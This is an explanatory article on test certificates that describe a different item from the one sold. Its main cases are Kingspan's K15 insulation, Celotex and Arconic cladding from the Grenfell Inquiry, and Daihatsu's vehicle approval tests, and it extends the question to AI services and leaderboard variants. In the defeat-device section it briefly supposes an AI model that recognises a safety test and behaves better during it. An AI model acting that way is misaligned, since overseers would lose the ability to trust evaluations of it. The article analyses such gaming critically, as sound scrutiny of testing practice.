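# Certifying a tested version that differs from the product sold or deployed

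## What a test certificate says about products that were not tested

A test certificate records that a laboratory tested a particular item and that the item met some requirement. Most people who rely on the certificate buy or use a different item. In January 1997, for example, a British laboratory fire-tested a cladding panel called Reynobond 160 PE, which earned the rating Class 0. By about 2000 Arconic, the company that sold it, was making Reynobond 55 PE, a panel with a different plastic core and different coatings. In 2006 Arconic's UK sales representative admitted in an email that the company had given customers certificates that did not apply to the products they were buying, according to *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024). It is part of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's report on the 2017 fire at a London tower block clad in the newer panel.

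Anyone who buys a product because of its certificate relies on two claims: that the item tested in the laboratory met the requirement, and that the item on sale matches the tested one in every respect that matters to the result. A passed test supports only the first claim, because the laboratory did not examine the item on sale. Whoever makes the second claim needs other evidence, such as production records or an engineering argument that the differences are harmless.

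Which differences between products matter depends on the requirement. A coating probably makes little difference to a panel's strength, but it can change how the panel burns, and the Inquiry found that the change of coatings meant that the 1997 data did not apply to Reynobond 55 PE. The Inquiry also rejected an argument from similarity that Claude Wehrle of Arconic made in his statement. He expected Reynobond 55 PE to achieve Class 0 because another panel, Reynobond 33 PE, had met the requirements in 2006, and Reynobond 55 PE had thicker aluminium skins and proportionally less polyethylene. Engineers do reason from a worse case to a better one, and such arguments can be sound, but nobody at Arconic explained what analysis, if any, supported this one. By then Arconic also had results for Reynobond 55 PE itself, from European tests in late 2004.

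### What the laboratory vouches for

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires every test report to state that the results relate only to the items tested. In its *Question on Reporting*, European Accreditation, the association of the bodies that vouch for European laboratories, considered a laboratory that had left this statement out. The laboratory argued that the serial number in the report identified the sample well enough. European Accreditation answered that the report must include the statement even if the customer agrees in writing to drop it.

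The laboratory may also know little about where its specimen came from. According to a summary of the standard by NIST (2018), the US measurement institute, laboratories are to state when results apply to the sample "as received" and add a disclaimer when information from the customer affects the results. Such information includes sampling. If the manufacturer picked the specimen, the report does not show whether it was typical.

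A2LA, an American accreditation body, said in April 2026 that manufacturers ask laboratories to add new model numbers to a report, sometimes years after the test, arguing that the new model is similar to the old one. Some regulators outside the United States require the report to include the exact part number of the imported product. A2LA says a laboratory may list the customer's model numbers in a clearly labelled annex if it knows them before it issues the report, but has no authority to decide that its results apply to those models. That decision belongs to the manufacturer or to a certifier, the body that issues a certificate or approval.

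Draft guidelines on certification schemes from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2025), say that a laboratory's finding that an item passed applies only to that item, while a certificate can cover the whole product, including units that nobody tested. Extending the result to those units adds a claim that they are the same as the tested item.

### Type tests and type approval

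Manufacturers often cannot test every unit, because some tests, such as fire tests, destroy the specimen. Instead, they run a type test on one or a few specimens and apply the result to every product of the same design. *Type test* (2001), an entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, requires the tested items to be "representative of the production". According to *Type Testing* in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, testing a representative specimen qualifies the design and "therefore" validates other products of the same design, materials and manufacture. Reynobond 55 PE had a different core from the tested product and came from a different factory, so this inference did not apply to it.

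A classification that applies to every panel the factory later makes can be based on very few specimens. The European fire test that a French laboratory ran on Reynobond 55 PE in December 2004 classifies a product by the mean result of three specimens. If that mean falls short, the laboratory may test two more, discard the highest and lowest results, and classify the product on the remaining three.

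Type approval is official permission to sell a design based on such tests. Under the 1958 treaty on vehicles (United Nations, 2016), an approval authority declares that a type of vehicle or part meets the requirements. The manufacturer then certifies that each unit it puts on the market is "identical with the approved product". Other countries that apply the same rules accept the approval without further testing. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the authority likewise issues a type-approval certificate for the type, and the manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle. A single "type" can contain several variants and versions under the EU definition.

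The UN agreement makes approval conditional on conformity of production, which means continuing checks that manufactured units still match the approved design. Before approving a type, the authority verifies that the manufacturer has procedures to keep production in line, though it may accept a general quality-management certificate as meeting that requirement. The manufacturer normally checks the products itself, running agreed tests at set intervals, keeping the records, and taking further samples when one fails. The authority reviews these controls at least once every three years. During a review, an inspector may pick samples at random, and must send samples for testing if the manufacturer's control looks unsatisfactory.

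### How much checking follows the certificate

Outside vehicle approval, the amount of checking after certification varies widely. ISO/IEC 17067 (ISO, 2013) sorts product certification schemes into types that differ mainly in what the certifier does after issuing the certificate. A second edition is to replace it, and ISO lists that edition as a final draft in the approval phase. The 2025 draft kept the same types.

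| Scheme type | What the certifier assesses first | What it keeps checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | One or more samples of a product type | Nothing |
| 1b | A whole batch, by sampling or by testing every unit | Nothing |
| 2 | Samples of the product | Samples from the market |
| 3 | Samples of the product | Samples from the factory, and the production process |
| 4 | Samples of the product | Samples from the factory, the market or both, and the production process |
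| 5 | Samples of the product | Samples as in type 4, plus the production process, the management system or both |
| 6 | A service or process | The management system, and the service or process itself |

Type 1a certification is a one-off test of a submitted specimen. The certificate describes the product type, but the certifier's statement does not cover later production. ISO assumes that the samples represent what the factory will go on to make, and the certifier may let the manufacturer use the certificate as the basis for its own declaration that later units conform. The manufacturer is therefore responsible for the claim that later units match the tested specimen. ISO does not allow a mark of conformity on products certified under type 1a, because it reserves the mark for schemes with continued checking or a certified batch. A buyer who sees only a certificate in a sales brochure could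 easily miss these limits.

Some schemes keep sampling products after certification. When a certifier takes a unit from a shop and tests it, it learns directly whether that unit meets the requirement, without relying on a claim that the unit is the same as the one originally tested. Market sampling (type 2) can catch faults that arise in distribution, but it takes a lot of resources and finds problems only after the product has spread. Factory sampling (type 3) may catch a problem before wide distribution, but it can't show what happens to the product on the way to the buyer. All of these schemes take samples periodically, so a change between two rounds can go unnoticed for a while.

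### How the sold item comes to differ

The claim that untested products are the same as the tested one fails in three main ways. The simplest is that the product changes after the test. Manufacturers switch suppliers, move factories, alter a recipe or update firmware, but keep the old certificate in the brochure. Kingspan, for example, went on selling its K15 insulation on the basis of a fire test of an earlier formulation. ISO's draft therefore allows a scheme to set rules on how far a product may change before the certifier has to assess it again.

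A manufacturer can also submit a special sample, meaning a specimen that was made, altered or chosen for the test and does not represent the products it sells. For example, a carmaker might fit its approval vehicle with parts that no customer's vehicle will have. The sample already differs from the product on the day of the test, so even a complete record of later production changes would not reveal the difference.

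A manufacturer may also submit the best-performing of several versions of a product, and the result then attaches to the name they all share. In the best-known recent case, Meta's AI model Llama 4 was ranked high on a public leaderboard, but the version tested was one that Meta did not release. It can be hard to distinguish a favourable variant from a special sample, and a variant tuned only to win the test is both.

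A defeat device makes a product behave differently when it detects a test, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did before US regulators exposed it in 2015. The tested car and the sold car can have identical parts and software, and the test result will still mislead. An AI model that recognised a safety test and behaved better during it would raise the same problem. Testing a unit from the production line in the usual way can expose a reformulated product or a special sample, but a product with a defeat device will pass again.

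Counterfeits are a different case because an outsider makes the product and uses the certified manufacturer's name and certificate. The manufacturer may be a victim. Model substitution, where an AI provider serves a different model from the one it names, looks similar to the user. But there the user's chosen supplier makes the swap, so it is a failure of the sameness claim.

### What has to match in an AI service

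For an insulation board, "the same product" means roughly the same recipe made in the same way, since no two boards are identical. Two copies of an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can be identical to the last bit. But identical weights are not enough to make two AI products the same, because users usually send requests to a service in which the weights are only one component.

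In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sorted the changes a provider can make after release into layers. At the model layer, the provider can retrain the weights or store them at lower numerical precision (quantization), which makes the model cheaper to run and can alter its answers. At the system layer, it can rewrite the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's message. It can also adjust safeguards, such as classifiers that screen requests and replies, and change which tools the model may use or how much computing it uses for an answer. It can change the rule that routes each request to a model. A company's chatbot and its programming interface may also behave differently even when they share a product name.

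A language model chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation between runs, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that it gives no assurance that the provider will still be serving the same model next month.

Everything in this list except the weights is part of the service's configuration, which can differ between two companies hosting the same model at the same time. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering by default to OpenAI's GPT-5 models, while OpenAI's own interface does not have that filtering. Together AI, a hosting company, states the precision at which it serves the open model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq does not disclose the precision it uses for the same weights. As with the coatings, whether such a difference matters depends on the test. A filter could greatly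 change the result of a test for harmful answers but barely affect a mathematics score.

"GPT-5" is the name of a product family. A snapshot is a fixed, named version that a user can call, and an alias is a label that the provider can move from one snapshot to another. If an evaluation reports only the family name, readers cannot tell which snapshot produced the result, even before considering prompts or filters. Most published AI scores resemble a type 1a certificate in that someone tested one version once. A hosted AI service is closer to the continuing services for which ISO designed type 6, where the certifier keeps assessing the service.

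### Deception, carelessness and disclosure

A difference between the tested product and the one sold amounts to deception only if someone knew about it and let buyers believe otherwise. The 2006 email is strong evidence of that, because its author told a senior executive and others at Arconic that the company had supplied the wrong certificates to see whether they would keep customers happy.

Poor change management can happen without such knowledge. For example, one department substitutes a component while another keeps sending out the certificate, and nobody is responsible for checking whether it still applies. A2LA says that late requests to add model numbers can look like attempts to reuse an old report for a different product, whatever the customer intends.

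Sellers disclose some differences. Microsoft documents its default filter, and Google tells developers that its auto-updated alias always points to the latest stable model. A user who reads those pages knows that an older test may not describe the current service, but the disclosure doesn't help a user who sees only a leaderboard score. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects users and that the provider does not disclose. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so a silent update may be deceptive or merely careless.

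Different kinds of evidence are useful for different questions. Public inquiries and company investigations draw on internal emails and testimony, so they are the best source on who knew what and when. But they tend to examine firms where something has already gone badly wrong, and their evidence can be incomplete. Three Arconic witnesses, including Wehrle, refused to testify to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, relying on a French law against giving evidence to foreign proceedings. Audits of leaderboard data can reveal a pattern across many AI developers but seldom a motive. Developers and safety evaluators sometimes choose to state in their documents which version the evaluators received. Surveys of deployed services, such as Abraham and Bucknall's, rely on what an outsider can observe. They can find that the link between test and product is missing, but this doesn't establish that the product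 changed. In controlled experiments, researchers swap the models themselves, so they know when a substitution has occurred. They can measure whether a user could detect a substitution, but not how often providers make one.

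## Insulation sold on fire tests of an earlier formulation

From 2006 onwards, Kingspan sold an insulation board for high-rise buildings by citing fire tests of an earlier foam with a different recipe. The board, Kooltherm K15, is rigid phenolic foam between foil facers, and builders install it behind the outer panels of a wall. K15 made up only about 5% of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, but the Grenfell Tower Inquiry gave it a long chapter because it thought Kingspan's testing and marketing had encouraged unethical practices among suppliers of insulation for tall buildings. The Inquiry concluded that Kingspan had relied on the old tests deliberately, rejecting the technical director's claim that this was a mistake.

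### A fire test of a whole wall

Approved Document B, the government's guidance on fire safety in buildings, advised designers to use only insulation of "limited combustibility" on buildings over 18 metres tall, unless the wall system had passed a large-scale fire test. K15 could never meet the definition of limited combustibility because it is a phenolic foam, which burns regardless of the gas used to expand it.

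That test is BS 8414. A laboratory builds a large section of external wall with its backing, insulation, outer panels and the barriers meant to stop fire travelling up the cavity. It sets a fire against the wall and records the temperatures. Part 1 covers walls with a masonry backing and Part 2 covers steel frames. BS 8414 sets out only the method. The pass criteria are in BR 135, published by the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory that for many years was the only one in Britain able to run the test. A system fails if, for example, the temperature at the upper sensors goes above 600°C within a set time. If the system meets the criteria, BRE can issue a classification report.

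A pass covers one combination of materials, and no single component can pass on its own. Anyone relying on a K15 test for a real building needed the building's wall to match the test wall, and the K15 delivered to the site to match the K15 tested. Kingspan misled customers about both. A careful designer knew what wall was being built and could ask whether it matched the test wall, but people outside Kingspan could not tell that the foam had changed, because the company did not tell the market.

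### The foam that passed and the foam on sale

Kingspan ran its first full BS 8414 test at BRE on 31 May 2005. The wall had a masonry backing and, instead of normal outer panels, a non-combustible cement-based board that nobody would have installed on a real building. Two Kingspan employees, Philip Heath and Ivor Meredith, told the Inquiry that the board was meant to represent all non-combustible panels, and that BRE had suggested a pass could support a report covering K15 with any of them. The system appeared to meet the criteria, but BRE never wrote that report. By January 2008 at the latest, Meredith had told his managers that "BRE are adamant that approval only applies to what is tested".

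The test used K15 that Kingspan called "old technology". After buying a Dutch company in 2003, Kingspan began changing its phenolic foams to improve their insulating performance and speed up production. It started expanding the foam with a mixture of pentane and isopropyl chloride instead of pentane alone, and began perforating the foil facers. The technical director, Malcolm Rochefort, said that the K15 on the market by September 2006 was the new version. Heath and Meredith agreed, but thought the factory had kept making some of the old foam until about August 2007.

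On 7 July 2005, five weeks after the successful test, the facer manufacturer, Lamtec, warned Kingspan in an email to Heath that perforated facers would significantly change the foam's fire performance, because gases from the burning foam could escape through the holes and burn in the open air. The Inquiry found that Kingspan seems to have ignored the email.

Rochefort defended the use of the earlier test by arguing that the two products were similar. The foams were chemically close, the foil had the same composition as before, and the holes took up less than 0.5% of the board's surface. This might have been a reasonable starting guess, but the area of the holes is a poor measure of their effect if they work as vents, and Lamtec had described that mechanism.

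Kingspan also had an internal procedure for assessing product changes, which included fire testing. Heath signed off the fire-testing part on 21 February 2008, about 17 months after the new board had reached the market. He and Meredith explained that signing off a part meant only that the work was "in hand", not that it was complete. The Inquiry said it was difficult to see what purpose the procedure had served.

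### How the new foam performed

Between December 2007 and June 2008, Kingspan and its partners tested four wall systems containing the new foam to BS 8414 Part 2, and all four failed. In the December 2007 test, fire got past the top barrier after 17 minutes, and BRE stopped the test early because it feared the laboratory would catch fire. Meredith called the test a "raging inferno" in his report to managers and wrote that the new K15 had burned ferociously "on its own steam". The old foam had turned to light ash and fallen away, according to a passage of the 2008 analysis reported by Inside Housing.

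Heath and Rochefort replied that BS 8414 tests a whole system, so other components might have caused the failures. This was a fair point, because the 2005 wall had cement-based boards on masonry, while the failed walls had either solid aluminium panels or rendered boards on steel frames. Comparing those tests cannot separate the effect of the foam from the effects of the other changes.

Kingspan also had evidence that compared the two foams directly. In April 2008 Meredith reported small-scale calorimeter tests, which measure the heat a burning sample gives off, on both foams. The new foam ignited faster and gave off twice the heat (or gave it off at twice the rate, as the Inquiry understood the report). Meredith had also told managers in January that the perforations had lowered the board's European fire classification, and minutes from July 2008 record someone saying that the perforations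 considerably reduced fire performance. The calorimeter results remove the basis for treating the two boards as interchangeable in a fire, though they do not show that a given wall would have passed with the old foam.

Staff discussed the difference among themselves. On 9 June 2008 Rochefort suggested supplying the old version to a sister company, Kingspan Off-Site, which had sponsored two of the failed tests, because "we can't carry on providing something that we know fails a fire test". Rochefort told the Inquiry that he had meant the whole market, but Heath and Meredith had not read it that way, and no other document mentions going back to the old foam for general sale. When Kingspan Off-Site asked why the insulation had kept burning for more than half an hour after the fire source was removed, the three men wrote back expressing surprise and pointing to details of the test rig. They did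 not mention that the 2005 pass was for a different foam. According to ITV News' *Insulation product used on Grenfell Tower failed 2007 fire test, inquiry hears* (2020), the company did not consider taking K15 off the high-rise market even after the first failure.

Kingspan also claimed that K15 had achieved Class 0, a British rating for how the surface of a product reacts to fire. The new board did not earn that rating before the Grenfell fire, and Meredith recorded numerous failed attempts in July 2007. Kingspan relied partly on tests in which a laboratory had fixed the foil facer to a non-combustible backing instead of the foam. One employee called this "a bit of a cheat". An adviser at another laboratory, Exova, had told Kingspan that the guidance could be read as permitting such a test, but had also advised the company to test the complete board before making any claim.

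### How the certificate came to cover an obsolete board

In October 2008 the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certifier that the building industry trusted, issued its first certificate for K15. The certificate included the 2005 test as evidence that "the product" met the criteria in BR 135. The BBA did not know that Kingspan had stopped selling the tested foam at least a year earlier, or that every system tested to BS 8414 with the current foam had failed.

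Kingspan's contract with the BBA obliged it to report any change to the product and any new information about its suitability, but Kingspan reported neither the reformulation nor the failures. Heath and a colleague, Gareth Mills, said they had assumed that the BBA knew about the new foam from its factory audits and quality plans. The Inquiry pointed out that this could not be right, because the BBA did not yet certify K15 when Kingspan changed the recipe and so had no audits or quality plans for it. Work on the certificate had begun years before the change, and the BBA was already asking for fire data in 2004.

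A factory visit before certification might also have exposed the change. The BBA did not make one for K15, apparently because it had already certified other Kingspan products and was satisfied with the company's quality standards. The BBA could infer something from that record about how consistently Kingspan made its boards, but not which formulation BRE had tested in 2005.

The BBA then let Kingspan write key parts of the certificate. The BBA's draft of June 2008 restricted K15 to buildings with no storey more than 18 metres above the ground. Meredith wrote that publishing this would be a "disaster", and Mills got the restriction removed from the front page. Mills also supplied the Class 0 claim, copied from a Kingspan brochure, and, in early October, the sentence about BR 135. The BBA's fire data came from tests of various products between 1991 and 2003, none of which was the board on sale.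 For buildings over 18 metres, the certificate referred readers to the certificate holder, Kingspan, for advice, and Kingspan almost always told them that K15 was suitable.

Within two months, in December 2008, the BBA tried to correct some of this by proposing to add to the certificate that the test had covered one specific construction on masonry walls. Heath forwarded the request to his colleagues with the words "Let the file gather dust, guys", and an amended certificate probably did not appear until July 2013. In the third version, in December 2013, the BBA stated more precisely that one specific build-up had passed and that any other combination of materials would need its own test. But Kingspan had still not told the BBA that the test had used the old foam, so a contractor who copied the tested wall exactly would still have built it with a different K15.

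Local Authority Building Control (LABC), the membership body for council building inspectors, relied on the BBA's work when it issued its own certificate in May 2009. It gave the assessment to David Jones, a council surveyor in Herefordshire, because the council was near Kingspan's factory. Jones had no experience of fire testing, and LABC had told him that he could take the BBA certificate at face value. He worked from that certificate, a Kingspan brochure and a meeting with Kingspan staff. The LABC certificate falsely stated that K15 could "be considered a material of limited combustibility". Nobody at Kingspan corrected the draft. Ten days after the date on the certificate, Heath ordered an end to fire testing of K15.

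LABC renewed its approval in August 2013, listing as evidence its own 2009 summary, the 2008 BBA certificate and another Kingspan brochure. None of this paperwork contained a successful large-scale test of the board on sale, though together it could give a building inspector the impression of several independent checks.

### The 2014 tests of boards that Kingspan did not sell

Wintech, a façade consultancy, had questioned K15's use on tall buildings since 2006, and in October 2013 it threatened to go public if Kingspan did not produce test data for steel-framed walls within six months. NHBC, the country's largest private building inspector, also pressed for evidence. Both were asking whether the tested wall matched real walls. Kingspan went back to BRE in January 2014.

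The first system it tested there failed in just under 15 minutes. Nobody has established which version of K15 the system contained. Meredith thought it was the board on sale, a colleague disagreed, and Kingspan's records for the Inquiry list the type as unknown. According to the Inquiry, the correspondence that followed shows that Rochefort, Meredith and Tony Millichap, the head of technical, did not think Kingspan had any K15 that could pass, and knew that the next test could not use the standard board.

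Kingspan made a trial version for the test on 19 March 2014, expanded with a different gas and faced with thicker, unperforated foil. That system failed too. Kingspan still obtained a test report, which later supported many "desktop assessments", in which someone argues from existing test data that an untested wall would comply.

On 7 July 2014 a system with another trial version of K15, installed behind terracotta tiles, finally passed. This board used the new gas and had 50-micron foil, perforated on one side only. The K15 on sale had perforated foil half as thick. Millichap confirmed that Kingspan had never made or sold the tested board commercially. Some of the staff seem to have taken care to hide that it was a trial board. The Inquiry heard evidence that Meredith had taken steps to have labels reading "trial" removed from the boards supplied to BRE. BRE described the insulation in its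 reports simply as a K15 board.

Kingspan announced the pass to NHBC, contractors and designers, and kept citing it in support of ordinary K15 for six years. Millichap, Rochefort and Adrian Pargeter, who became head of marketing in late 2014, all denied knowingly misusing it. Pargeter said he had discovered the problem only in February 2019. The Inquiry rejected all three accounts because the men had written, approved or read documents that used the result in this way.

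### Several foams under one name

In *BS 8414 Test Reports of systems incorporating K15*, an appendix to his witness statement, Pargeter listed the insulation in the 2005, 2014 and 2015 tests simply as "K15". He left out the four failures of 2007 and 2008. He marked the classification report for the failed March 2014 test "not commissioned", although BRE had found that the system did not meet the criteria. The record looks rather different when it includes the versions of K15 that the Inquiry identified.

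| Test date | Version of K15 | Outer panels | Met BR 135? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2005 | Old formulation | Cement-based board | Yes |
| 20 December 2007 | New formulation | Solid aluminium | No |
| 9 April 2008 | New formulation | Rendered board | No |
| 24 April 2008 | New formulation | Solid aluminium | No |
| 6 June 2008 | New formulation | Rendered board | No |
| 7 January 2014 | Unknown | Laminate | No |
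| 19 March 2014 | Trial version | Laminate | No |
| 7 July 2014 | Trial version | Terracotta tiles | Yes |
| 23 March 2015 | New formulation | Mineral composite | Yes |

In one passage the Inquiry states that nobody carried out a BS 8414 test on a system with the new foam until 23 March 2015. Read literally, this contradicts its detailed account of the four earlier failures. The passage cites the 2015 test and classification reports, so the Inquiry probably meant the first test that led to a classification. BRE issued that classification on 8 June 2015, when the new board had been on the market for almost nine years.

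BRE issued a classification report for the 2005 test even later, in September 2015. The report certified the performance of a wall whose insulation Kingspan had stopped making at least eight years before. A reader who went by the report's date would have thought the evidence was current.

### Kingspan's admissions and its defence

Kingspan withdrew the 2005 and 2014 reports in October 2020, while the Inquiry was investigating. UKAS, the national body that accredits laboratories and certifiers, learned of the withdrawal only in March 2021, when an employee noticed an article in the construction press.

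Kingspan now accepts that it should have repeated the 2005 test with the new foam after the change in 2006, and should have made clear that the two tests of March and July 2014 used research variants. It admits less about the certificates, accepting only that parts of the early versions were "capable of being misunderstood" and that it should have raised this with the certifiers. It describes the failings as historical and confined to part of its British insulation business. Eversheds Sutherland, a law firm hired by Kingspan, audited the reforms in January 2024 and found that Kingspan had carried out all the recommendations.

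The company's main defence is that it had no role in designing the refurbishment and did not know that contractors had used K15 on the tower. It blames the spread of the fire on the polyethylene-cored cladding, which it did not make, and reads the Inquiry's final report as finding that the type of insulation was immaterial. The Inquiry found that the cladding was the main reason the fire spread, but its first phase also found that the foam insulation behind the panels had contributed to the fire's speed and extent. Even if this defence clears the company of causing the deaths at Grenfell, it has no bearing on whether customers elsewhere received the board that the test reports described.

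Kingspan (2020) also told the Inquiry that tests in 2015, in 2016 and after the fire had "supported and validated" its earlier claims, so walls built in reliance on the three flawed tests were safe. This argument has some force for the July 2014 result. Pargeter lists an April 2015 test of K15 behind terracotta tiles from the same supplier, and BRE classified that system, although it later had to reissue the report because the description of the wall contained errors. The argument is much weaker for the 2005 result, which Kingspan had used to support K15 behind all kinds of panels. Later passes with particular panels cannot validate such a general claim. Kingspan also had none of these later results when it was selling the board between 2006 and 2014, and the BS 8414 tests it did have of the board on sale were all failures.

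Kingspan also reports receiving enquiries about roughly 170 projects that may contain K15, and says it knows of only a small number that needed remedial work. The 170 includes only projects that someone enquired about, so it gives little idea of how many buildings contain the board.

### Celotex and Arconic

Most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower was Celotex RS5000, a different type of foam (polyisocyanurate). Celotex had previously sold the same board as FR5000, which earned its Class 0 fire rating in November 2011. In August 2012 Celotex switched one of its two production lines to a different polyol, a main ingredient of the foam, so boards from the two lines had different recipes but the same name. The Inquiry found no sign that anyone had considered the effect on fire performance. The BBA had expressly warned Celotex to report any change of formulation, but Celotex did not report this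 one. It is unknown whether the new polyol made the board burn differently.

Celotex's more serious deception concerned the wall around the board. Its first BS 8414 system failed in February 2014, when flames went over the top of the rig after 26 minutes. For the second attempt, in May, Celotex used thicker outer panels and added 6 mm boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn, at the height of the upper temperature sensors and at the top of the rig. It covered these boards with thinner panels so that the surface stayed roughly level, and the system passed.

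The test report did not list the magnesium oxide boards. Celotex's marketing team noticed that one photograph in the draft showed them and asked BRE to remove it. BRE kept the photograph but did not correct the description, and two BRE reviewers missed the discrepancy. Celotex then published a guide that listed the tested components and warned that the result applied only to them. The list wrongly omitted the boards, so a builder who followed the guide would have built a wall without the parts that had probably helped the tested wall pass.

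BRE could have prevented this by keeping a chain of custody. It did not carefully identify the materials that arrived for a test or make sure the finished rig matched the drawings. For the May test it had only the drawings of the February rig. The Inquiry concluded that Philip Clark, who ran the test for BRE, knew about the extra boards and left them out of the report to help Celotex, though Clark denied it.

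Celotex also reported thermal conductivity measurements selectively. The standard for its foam required at least one measurement a day. From 2009 or earlier, Celotex took several a day, declared the best one and kept the others from the BBA's auditors. Each figure came from a production board, but the published value overstated how well a typical board insulated.

The closest parallel to the K15 case is Arconic's use of a 1997 test of Reynobond 160 PE to sell its successor, Reynobond 55 PE. The laboratory had expressly limited its results to the specimens tested. Two weeks after the Grenfell fire, Claude Wehrle sent an American colleague a list of all the relevant certifications Arconic held, and the 1997 test was not on it. The Inquiry took this as a sign that he did not really believe the test applied to the newer panel.

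Arconic also hid a difference that arose after the panel left the factory. Fabricators either riveted the panels flat or folded them into trays called cassettes, the form used at Grenfell. In European tests in December 2004, the riveted form appeared to achieve Class B, though Wehrle later wrote that Arconic had been "arranging" the system to pass. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panel was giving off too much heat. Arconic sent the BBA only the riveted result, and in January 2008 the BBA certified the panel without distinguishing between the two forms.

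### Where the evidence comes from

An ordinary reader would not have discovered these substitutions from any of the three manufacturers' test reports. The Inquiry could reconstruct them because it had the companies' internal emails, minutes and draft documents, and could order witnesses in Britain to appear. The Attorney General promised that prosecutors would not use witnesses' evidence against them, which may have encouraged some to be frank. The Metropolitan Police, which was running a parallel criminal investigation, obtained documents from Arconic's French offices through European Investigation Orders and passed them to the Inquiry.

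Heath's denials about the BBA certificate were contradicted by emails in which he and his colleagues discussed what they could get the BBA to accept. During the test, BRE's head-camera recordings picked up Clark talking to Celotex staff about the added board. Dated documents also show that Kingspan had four failures and the calorimeter results months before it obtained the certificate. If it had discovered the foam's behaviour only afterwards, its reliance on the 2005 test in its application could have been careless.

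The evidence is still incomplete because Kingspan had no single record of the fire tests on its new foam, and BRE could not produce a delivery note for the magnesium oxide boards. The Inquiry's findings are not criminal convictions, and some depend on which witnesses it believed when their accounts conflicted.

The Inquiry could not establish how often manufacturers sell products on the tests of earlier versions, because it looked closely at only a handful of products. It saw no reason to think that the BBA's failings were confined to the certificates the Inquiry had examined, and it thought LABC's failings were unlikely to be exceptions. These are reasonable inferences from how the two bodies worked, but nobody sampled their other certificates. The lack of earlier scandals is weak evidence that the practice was rare, because the people who might have found problems did little checking. Between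 2008 and 2016, UKAS staff watched BRE carry out only one BS 8414 test. Accreditation was voluntary, and UKAS could do no more than suspend or withdraw it if a body fell short. The Inquiry concluded that only the government could make sure that someone monitored the whole system.

Some evidence suggests that the practice spread through competition. Celotex could not understand how Kingspan was selling a combustible board for tall buildings, but it was losing sales and wanted a competing product. It assigned a recent graduate, Jonathan Roper, to develop one. Roper worked out that customers did not understand the test and that Kingspan was taking advantage of this. In November 2013 he warned his manager that "doing the right thing" would mean re-educating the whole market, probably with a lawsuit. Celotex launched RS5000 in August 2014 with a slogan it had taken from Kingspan's brochure.

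## Special parts and software fitted for vehicle approval tests

Kingspan passed its July 2014 fire test with a board that it never sold. Some Japanese manufacturers similarly used special parts or software in type-approval tests of vehicles and engines. The best-documented cases involve Daihatsu, which makes small cars, and Toyota Industries, which makes forklifts and diesel engines. Both companies belong to the Toyota group.

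### Door linings cut to break without sharp edges

In April 2023 Daihatsu admitted that it had altered the inside lining of the front doors for side-collision tests of four models for overseas markets. Combined sales of two of these, the Toyota Yaris ATIV and the Perodua Axia, had already reached 88,123 cars, according to Daihatsu (2023). The third was due to go into production that June, and the fourth was still in development. Daihatsu developed and tested the Toyota models, and Toyota then applied for approval, relying on Daihatsu's tests.

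The lining is a plastic panel that can break in a collision and leave sharp edges beside the occupant. Testers cut into the back of the panel by hand so that it would break without leaving sharp edges, according to the Daihatsu Independent Third-Party Committee's *調査報告書（概要版）* (2023), the summary of an investigation that Daihatsu commissioned. They wanted to be certain of passing because a failure would have delayed the launch. Because of the cuts, the tests could not show how an ordinary lining would break or whether it would have failed. Daihatsu says that the cars met the rules when it repeated the tests with the proper parts.

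### How many of the irregularities were special samples

The committee found 174 further irregularities across 25 categories of test, 64 models and three engines, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). The oldest dated from 1989, and irregularities became more common from 2014.

At most 28 of the 174 cases involved special samples. Those 28 involved altering or adjusting something physical, but the committee counted test equipment together with vehicles, so some may not have involved special samples. In another 143 cases, staff put false information in the test reports they submitted, and in the other three they manipulated the underlying data.

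Some of the false entries hid the fact that a test was missing. For the Cast, a small car, staff did not test the driver's headrest and reported a test of the passenger's headrest in its place. Other entries hid the fact that a test was too severe. In pedestrian-protection tests of the Copen sports car, the impact speed was above the permitted range, which made the test harder to pass. Staff recorded a lower speed to avoid explaining this to the examiners. The false speed is no reason to think that the tested Copen differed from the ones on sale.

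### Airbags fired by a timer

The most serious special samples involved airbags. In a production car, sensors detect the impact and an electronic control unit triggers the airbag. When Daihatsu ran side-collision tests for the Move in 2014 and the Cast in 2015, it had not yet developed the control unit, so the testers fired the side airbags with a timer. In one version of the Cast, they also fired the curtain airbags this way. Daihatsu also used a timer in frontal-collision tests of the Gran Max truck and its sister models, the Toyota Town Ace and Mazda Bongo.

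A timer inflates the airbag at a moment the testers have chosen. The test can then show how well an inflated airbag protects a dummy. It cannot show whether the production control unit would detect the collision and inflate the airbag in time, so a car whose airbags inflated too late on the road could pass.

The committee found that the testers knew the airbags were supposed to fire by themselves. They weighed this against the development schedule and told themselves that safety would not suffer. Their motive differed from that of the staff who cut the door linings; they used a timer on the Move and the Cast because the control unit Daihatsu was seeking approval for did not exist yet.

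In 2019 and 2020, after problems with several applications, two departments looked into how to keep the prototypes used for approval tests identical to production cars. They warned a meeting attended by top management that building every design change into the prototypes would require a longer schedule. Daihatsu added two weeks and decided to include only changes to parts that affected performance. That decision is defensible in principle, but it relied on staff to judge correctly which parts affected performance while working to a schedule that the committee considered far too tight.

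### Diesel engines with adjusted fuel injection

On 29 January 2024 Toyota Industries published its outside committee's findings on three diesel engines that the company had developed for Toyota cars, vans and light trucks. Applicants for approval in Japan must declare an engine's maximum power, which Toyota Industries measured in its own laboratory without a government examiner present. Its staff had changed settings in the engine's control software for the test, so that the engine injected a different amount of fuel at some speeds, including the speed at which it reached maximum power. Ten vehicle models used the engines worldwide, six of them in Japan, according to Toyota (2024).

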